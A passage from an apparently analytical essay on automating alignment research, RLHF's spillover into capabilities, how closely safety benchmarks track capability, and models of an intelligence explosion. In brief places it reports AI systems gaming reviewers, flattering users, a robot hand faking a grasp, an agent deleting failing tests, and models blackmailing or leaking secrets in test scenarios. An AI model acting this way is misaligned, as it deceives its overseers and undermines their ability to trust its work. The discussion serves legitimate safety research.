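Carlsmith replied that this problem isn't special to alignment. A company that asks an AI for a better network design can't be sure it got the best one either. That is a fair answer if the aim is only to match human experts, who also overlook things. But a company that misses a better design has a slightly less efficient model and can still measure how good its design is, whereas it can't measure a danger that nobody has thought of.

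In the essay, Carlsmith gives another reason why reviewing an AI's work may be harder than reviewing a colleague's. People judge research partly by where it came from. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer also usually has good reason to think that a human colleague tried to get the right answer, not merely one that would pass review.

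Even if judging alignment research is easier than producing it, judging it could still be too hard. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He also doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could assess a new result in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated it for them. Human experts might have the same trouble with research far beyond their own level, though he expects work at the level of the best humans to be much easier to assess.

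### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith's plan starts by automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then uses the resulting agents to help automate the rest, so it doesn't require all alignment research to be easy to evaluate.

He is optimistic about this first part. Alignment researchers can read and change every number inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Their experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments. Capabilities researchers, too, have trouble with AI systems that flatter them or exploit a badly written test. Companies have commercial reasons to solve such problems, because they also want AI to find drugs and plan business strategy, where success is hard to measure quickly. He says that, deliberate sabotage aside, readers should expect alignment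 research to be about as hard to automate as other advanced research unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.

Carlsmith himself gives some specific reasons. A flaw in the case for a model's safety might leave no second chance, whereas a failed training run wastes only time and money. Companies may also automate capabilities research first and other sciences much later, so any general method for judging fuzzy work could come too late for alignment. Most importantly, some alignment research is conceptual, and people have a poor record of settling questions that they can only think and argue about. This would slow alignment research in particular, a conclusion Griffin also reaches from the danger of testing.

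Carlsmith's answer is to point a huge amount of automated empirical research at the problem of judgement. Agents could run experiments such as these:

- Keep recent string-theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find them.
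- Train a model only on text up to a certain date and test its forecasts against what happened next.
- Train a model on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence of how it would do on problems too hard for them to grade.

If a method worked well across such tests, people would have a reason to trust it on conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith doesn't think this is circular, because people can build an AI that does physics without first doing a lot of physics themselves, and perhaps the same is true of conceptual research.

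One reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. He thought the experiment behind the first figure had measured how quickly the chemical drifted out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers had assumed this was reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers, so a researcher would also have to ask whether each experiment measured the right thing.

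Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests what the mistake might be, researchers can test the suggestion. The example therefore stays within ordinary science by his definition, which depends on how people check a claim, not on how they came up with it. But an agent trained only on whether its experiments succeed may never make that suggestion, and then people are left with the paper that "looks good". Repeating the objection test would not reveal the mistake to the flattery team, because each run would correctly show that the model had stopped backing down.

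Planted mistakes have a similar weakness, because somebody had to think of them, and a method that finds them may miss mistakes that nobody has thought of. The red-team exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose has the same problem. These experiments can show that a method of checking is bad, but a good result is less conclusive.

Another reader questioned the order of the steps. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. Yet the MVP's tasks include seeing whether the pieces of the research add up to a sensible plan. The reader worried that Carlsmith was implicitly shifting hard conceptual work back and forth between the periods before and after the MVP, without ever establishing who would do it.

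Some conceptual work clearly has to be done before conceptual research is first handed over to AI. Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for an MVP is partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He hopes the new conceptual work is small enough for people to do with limited AI help. The first hand-over would therefore depend on the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, made without help from trusted agents.

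Carlsmith's sequence still seems better than waiting for people to do all the conceptual work themselves. It also overlaps substantially with the AISI proposals, since both involve testing methods of judgement on problems with known answers and studying how skills carry over to problems without them. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the outcome. Carlsmith agreed with another commenter that capabilities research may be easier to automate because its final measures, such as revenue, are much harder to dispute.

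### When better agents aren't enough

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, criticises another assumption in the plan to automate alignment research. This assumption, which the paper calls the "big" claim, is that a lack of AI capability holds alignment research back, so more capable models will speed it up as they become more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

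The paper replies that useful automated alignment research depends on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers matter more than a shortage of intelligence. Capable agents are of little use to an organisation unless somebody gives them compute, decides who reviews their work and has the authority to delay a release when the results are bad. If setting up these arrangements took four months after the agents became available, it would use up a third of a 12-month period or two thirds of a 6-month one.

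The Superalignment team's reported shortage of compute is a good example of such a barrier, since a more intelligent model would not have changed it. But it is only one case, from a time when models were too weak to do much alignment research anyway. It shows that an institution can obstruct the work, but not that such obstruction matters more than the quality of the agents.

Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. AI systems also tend to do best at tasks that people have worked hard to make them good at. Somebody has to build the tools and fix the problems particular to alignment research, but better agents could do part of that work, perhaps quickly.

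Capabilities research also needs compute, tools and managers, but AI companies have been organising themselves around it for years. A coding team that wants to try a new agent already has benchmarks, a budget and customers. An alignment team may first have to argue for compute, and it will be doing so just when the same agents have made capabilities experiments more profitable.

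## Do the results of alignment research also make AI more capable?

Even if a company restricts its automated researcher to alignment work, and keeps to that rule when a competitor pulls ahead, capabilities progress could still speed up because the company is free to use the alignment team's findings. Whether this happens depends on separation by result. In one well-documented case, alignment researchers at OpenAI began developing a training method in 2017 that helped turn a language model into ChatGPT five years later.

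### How an alignment method became a product technique

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust the reward model until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, usually with this formula:

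chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 88% if A scores two points more. Further training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike the ones people compared.

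Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. The flattery team would struggle to define flattery, but its members could easily say which of two replies is more flattering.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible alignment strategies would have people judge a model's actions and train the model to do what they rated highly. He expected the basic version to have problems, since consequences are hard to judge and a model might turn on people too quickly for them to correct it. But most ML researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in problems that would come later. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could start working on fixes, such as having AI systems debate each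 other.

The first project went surprisingly well, but an early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team to work on language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and improved RLHF until it seemed ready for products, and some members left the team to apply it to them. Leike took over when Christiano left in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

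A product team could use an alignment team's reward-modelling method almost unchanged. A reward model trained on people's preferences will favour whatever those people prefer, whether that is polite answers, correct answers or working code.

RLHF also created new work for alignment researchers. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists the objection that the method rewards whatever convinces the human judge, true or not. It mentions a simulated robot hand from the 2017 project that learnt to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Sycophancy is a similar problem, because people who enjoy praise tend to choose the answer that praises them.

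### How much did it speed up AI?

Christiano thinks RLHF had only a small effect on AI progress, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He compares avoiding RLHF to slow AI down to opposing a better tax code so that people will resent taxes more. In a footnote added much later, he makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

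One commenter was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. They thought RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

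Two OpenAI models from 2022 allowed a rough comparison of training methods. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 a real but modest improvement. Other readers pointed out that the two models might have had different training data, which could explain some of the difference. The critic later brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

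Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano probably accepted that estimate. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building AGI and partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would mean RLHF brought AGI closer by four to eight weeks or more.

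Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment team's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, the work did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If the team's work gave alignment researchers a few extra years with RLHF, it also gave product teams an earlier start.

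These estimates are guesses about a single method, and even the highest is only a few months. But Christiano's more general reassurance may not hold if alignment research is automated. He expects safety research to contribute little to capabilities because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed capabilities up. If a company ran thousands of copies of an automated alignment researcher, the first reason would no longer apply. Even if only one alignment finding in fifty helped capabilities, enough findings could make a noticeable difference.

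### Which safety tests track capability?

When a company announces that its new model is more truthful than the last one, the improvement might come from alignment research or just from the model's greater knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how often safety benchmarks fail to distinguish the two. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

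They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, a technique Epoch AI also used. This sum was each model's capability score. Scores ranged from about −7.6 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B, and the sum captured 70.8% of the variation between models. A single sum still captures most of the variation among newer models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a different set of benchmarks.

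Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and correlated that ranking with the models' capability scores.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used to study scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
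| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that disguise harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
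| WMDP, biology questions | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the top four rows are as closely tied to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues found a similarly close tie for around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so the flattery team could not have counted on bigger models to solve its problem.

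ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may tend to track capability more closely than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

How researchers turn a property into a score can matter as much as the property itself. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error:

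Brier score = squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their first terms are zero. The second term is about 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a much better calibration score even though the two are equally well calibrated.

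### What researchers have found since

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. Refusing harmful requests was distinct from capability, but models that were good at it also tended to refuse harmless requests.

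Findings conflict on whether more capable AI agents are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers long tasks on a computer, finds that more capable models were generally safer. The results for honesty fall between these two. An undated forum post, *Smarter models lie less*, reports correlations of 0.15 to 0.52 between honesty and scores on three capability benchmarks, each based on fewer than 30 models.

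Part of the conflict comes from small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. The companies' choices may matter, but the study was exploratory and couldn't establish the cause.

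Comparing models from the same company avoids some of these problems. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general improvement alone.

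### Two readings of a high correlation

A safety score can rise with capability because the test actually measures capability. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

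The score can also rise because more capable models really are safer in that respect. If someone asks an agent to delete last year's backups, a weak agent might misread the dates and delete this year's as well. A more capable agent makes fewer such mistakes, so the owner's files are safer. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misalignment, OpenAI similarly noticed that reasoning models such as o3 tended to do best.

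The correlation is the same in either case, so researchers have to look at the questions themselves. They can also train a single model for safety and check whether its safety score rises while its other scores stay the same.

Even then, a correlation between models is only indirect evidence about separation by result, because it indicates whether more capable models score better on safety, not whether alignment findings make models more capable. The August study at Anthropic came closer to testing this second question, and its alignment fixes lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases. But where a safety benchmark tracks capability closely, an automated researcher told to raise the score may find it easiest to make the model more capable.

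### Defining alignment research by its approach

If results can help both alignment and capabilities, it is hard to say what should count as alignment research. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against classifying research by its effects. He says researchers can't predict these effects well because major discoveries tend to be useful in many areas, much as Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo would call most ML research neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it only improves performance on narrow tasks.

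He suggests two other criteria. One is whether the research focuses on a model's worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour. The other is whether it tries to understand the model, especially what goes on inside it, instead of just making it work. Together they give a grid:

| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Making models bigger | RLHF | Resisting deliberate attacks |
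| Studying behaviour | Science of training methods | Scalable oversight | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do |
| Studying cognition | Finding concepts inside a model | Working out a model's internal mechanisms | Theory of how agents reason |

Ngo classifies research close to the top left corner as capabilities research and research close to the bottom right as alignment research, with a spectrum in between.

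He compares worst-case work to cybersecurity. Ideally, all software engineers would build security in from the start, and most software engineering would count as security work. In practice, building a very secure system takes different skills from ordinary programming, and it rarely happens unless a team makes security its main priority. There is always pressure to give up a little protection against rare disasters for better everyday performance. A company might therefore get plenty of average-case alignment from its product teams but very little worst-case alignment.

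Ngo's grid is better for deciding what to work on than for predicting who will benefit. A theory of how models form goals would be in the alignment corner, but a capabilities team might still find it extremely useful. *Safetywashing* takes nearly the opposite view of theory. Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments are a poor guide to what improves safety, and they want new safety benchmarks to come with a measured correlation with capability. But they could study only areas with established benchmarks, which excludes much of Ngo's bottom row.

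### How far different results carry over

Nobody seems to have measured how much each kind of alignment result helps capabilities research, so the ordering below, from most helpful to least, is rough.

Better reward signals are probably the alignment results that do the most to make AI more capable, and RLHF is the obvious example. A method that makes a reward model harder to exploit would help both the team working on flattery and the team working on coding, just like the fix for unstable training.

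Scalable oversight comes close behind, because capabilities teams also need to judge work that people can't easily check. AI critics have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless, and correcting them could make the next model better at almost anything. Ren and colleagues regard much of this field as capabilities research under another name, which seems too harsh. They show that scores on the datasets used in oversight experiments track capability, but this doesn't settle whether the methods have a separate use in catching a model that is trying to mislead its judges. A team that measures how often judges miss a planted flaw learns something about safety whether or not the model's answers improve.

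It is less clear how much interpretability research makes AI more capable. Researchers can use what they find inside a model to inspect its reasoning, but they can also strengthen a useful feature to improve the model's performance. So far, learning that a certain neuron responds to mentions of Canada has not shown anyone how to build a more capable model. A general theory of how networks learn might, so interpretability could contribute more to capabilities as the field succeeds.

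A test for deception mostly produces a warning. Knowing that a model lies in 3% of conversations doesn't make the model better at fixing bugs. Building the test might make AI more capable, though. Christiano would like researchers to create small, safe examples of models that behave well until they have a chance to cheat. One commenter on his post objected that the most realistic examples would need some of the same abilities that make future systems dangerous, so searching for them could advance capabilities. This is less of a concern when researchers test for deception in models that already exist.

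Monitoring doesn't change the model's abilities, since a separate system watches what the model does and blocks dangerous actions. But it can speed up capabilities research indirectly. A company that trusts its monitor may let agents run experiments overnight that people used to supervise, and some of those experiments will be about capabilities.

Formal guarantees probably contribute least to capabilities. A proof that a system can never send data outside the company's network doesn't make the system better at anything else. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the mathematical theory of agents, kept some of its research secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

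A company that wanted to limit the carry-over could start its automated researcher at the bottom of this list. But agents do best when they have a clear score to improve, and there are more such scores at the top of the list.

### Is alignment just part of being useful?

Some people think the distinction between alignment and capabilities research is overdrawn. They argue that alignment makes a system predictable and controllable, and that a system has to be both to be usable. For example, a coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is both misaligned and a bad product. On this view, companies have good reason to pay for alignment, and we should expect the results to make AI more valuable.

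Alignment research can make AI more useful, as RLHF did. Some of this effect seems less worrying because a model that does what people ask isn't necessarily better at the things that make AI dangerous. Christiano makes this point about RLHF, which he thinks sped up progress mainly by making AI more useful.

But customers can only pay for what they notice. They will eventually notice if a model deletes a test, but they may like the product more if it flatters them. A customer may also want something that harms other people, such as a phishing campaign, and would find a model that helps with it useful. The behaviour that most worries alignment researchers might appear once in a million conversations, or only when a model could do serious damage, so the model's developer may have no commercial reason to look for it.

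## Would an automated ML researcher set off an intelligence explosion?

If an automated researcher can do ML research of any kind, a company with competitors will almost certainly use some copies of it for capabilities research. Step 3 of the worry, that capabilities research speeds up, therefore seems likely to hold to some degree. Step 4 depends on how large the speed-up is and whether it keeps growing.

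Suppose the automated researcher doubles the pace of AI progress. If the pace stays there, the company makes two years of progress every year, which is a modest speed-up. But the pace might keep rising, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips, because each better system is also a better researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that goes very far. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI-driven progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less, which is the more useful meaning here.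 That paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues think this conclusion is hasty, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down even at a company that has automated all its research.

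Rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop is sustaining itself, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that rapid progress can have other causes, and that improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone notices progress speeding up.

### How better software could produce more researchers

Software here means the methods, data and code that developers use to train and run models. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers can improve the software again. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a small early example. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

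The first jump could be much bigger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would switch all the chips now serving its customers to research.

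What happens after that jump depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. A simple model needs only two quantities. S is the level of the software, and R is all the research effort that has gone into it so far:

S = R^r

The number r measures how well research pays off. The model also assumes that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips is fixed, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to S. The time each doubling takes then follows in a few steps:

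1. To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. By then the software is twice as good, so the AI researchers get through twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes about 0.89 times as long and the loop speeds up. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes about 1.19 times as long, so the loop slows down. If r is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and takes the same time as the last.

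The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of the software | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5th | 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 9th | 24 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 13th | 48 | 6 | 1.5 |

Even with r at 1.2, the acceleration is fairly gentle at first. After 12 doublings, the software is 4,096 times as good as at the start, but the pace has risen only fourfold. A tenfold rise would require software a million times as good as at the start. There may not be that much room for improvement, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

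The doubling times in the last column also add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. People who use such models usually think growth follows the curve for a while and then something stops it.

The model leaves out several things that could stop an intelligence explosion early. AI researchers may need chips for their experiments, there may be tasks that only people can do, and training a new AI system takes time. Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. However, AI systems can generate some of their own training data in subjects such as maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

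The model could be too conservative because it leaves out gains in the AI systems' intelligence. It treats doubling software efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, because the AI systems become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. A developer could also use the research to make them smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

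### How good are the estimates of r?

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combines r with other uncertain numbers: the size of the first jump, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

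Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI. For three fields of AI research, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a loop that slows down. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

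Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if nothing else slowed it down. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

This is faster than the simple model would give for the same r of about 1.39. Chan and colleagues also include a number for how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and the averaged estimate is 1.40. Taken literally, this means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most such models, including Whitfill and Wu's, cap this number at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Setting it to 1 and keeping r the same stretches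 the 17 months to about 23, which is a small change in the date. The conclusion is more sensitive to r and would be different if r were 0.8.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. They measured software by how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Most estimates also ignore post-training and better tools, so the real r could be higher.

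The most serious problem is probably that compute was growing quickly throughout the period. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If researchers get all the credit for gains that also depended on more chips, the estimate of r is too high. An automated researcher working with a fixed number of chips would then achieve less than the history suggests.

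Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. The inputs include chips for experiments as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

Their answer also depends on the measure of efficiency they use. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different parts of the training process and different model sizes. If research inputs tripled each year, these estimates would imply a return between about 0.4 and 2.1.

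### Would there be enough chips for the extra researchers?

Suppose the coding team has a hundred ideas for mixing code and ordinary text in its training data. It needs chips to try each mixture. If the company gives the team a thousand AI researchers and no extra chips, the team will soon have a hundred thousand ideas but can run only about as many experiments as before. The new researchers can choose experiments more carefully and design ones that need less computing, but after a while most of them may be waiting for chips.

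How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. The symbol σ, which Kwa used for coding and the rest of a researcher's job, can measure this too. If chips and labour count equally to begin with, the number of chips is fixed, and a company has L times as much research labour as before, a standard formula gives:

speed-up = (½ + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

| Research labour | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up if σ = 0.83 |
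|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 2.0 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 |

The right-hand column is close to an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about thirtyfold. That limit would rule out progress that accelerates forever, but it would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days, which is little comfort to people worried about running out of time. At a σ of 0.5, by contrast, the company could at most double its pace.

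Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared the cost of compute with researchers' pay and looked at how much of each the companies used.

Their first model treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. As compute became much cheaper relative to people, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means the companies could substitute compute and people for each other quite easily. The condition for an explosion is then the same as in the simple model, that r is above 1.

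In the second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading AI models. As those models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The companies still spent a growing share on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

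Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause one. They consider this fairly implausible. Changing only how they count compute therefore changes their conclusion from a possible explosion to almost certainly none.

The data can't settle the choice. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to guess some of the figures. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The ratio's size wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In the second model, a constant ratio also means that every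 company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

More efficient software doesn't obviously solve the problem. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, and an experiment at that model's scale takes as much of the company's compute as before. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand tests with the compute now needed for one. They can already make some predictions from very small models. If AI researchers turned out to be much better at this than people, the number of chips would matter less. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

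The number of chips can also grow, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

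Experiments on the companies' own teams could give a better answer than old accounts. A company could randomly assign some teams extra AI researchers and others extra compute, then compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Do Leike's reasons for expecting a delay still hold?

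Leike told Filan in 2023 that the story of a self-improving researcher would be messier in practice. He gave two reasons to expect some delay: big training runs take a long time, and it is unknown how many easy efficiency gains there are. He still called a fast take-off "reasonably likely" and thought developers should prepare for very rapid progress. As examples of how fast it might be, he mentioned AI systems for Go and for the video games Dota and StarCraft, which had improved a lot from one week to the next.

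According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the table with r at 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months and later ones take less, so the software would be improving faster than the company could train new models from scratch.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. If a delay stops this from shrinking towards zero, capabilities can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each system improves on the last. But they can still grow enormously. If each generation takes exactly three months, and the improvements are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, the system is 1,024 times as good after a year. Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, a possibility that the usual equations miss.

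A company may also be able to avoid some of the waiting. It can keep improving one model through post-training, or find cheaper ways to run it, without repeating the original training. It can also train more efficiently to reach the same capability in less time. Nobody knows how far these methods can go, so Leike's point about training runs still holds, but it supports a limit on the fastest possible pace more than a prediction of slow progress.

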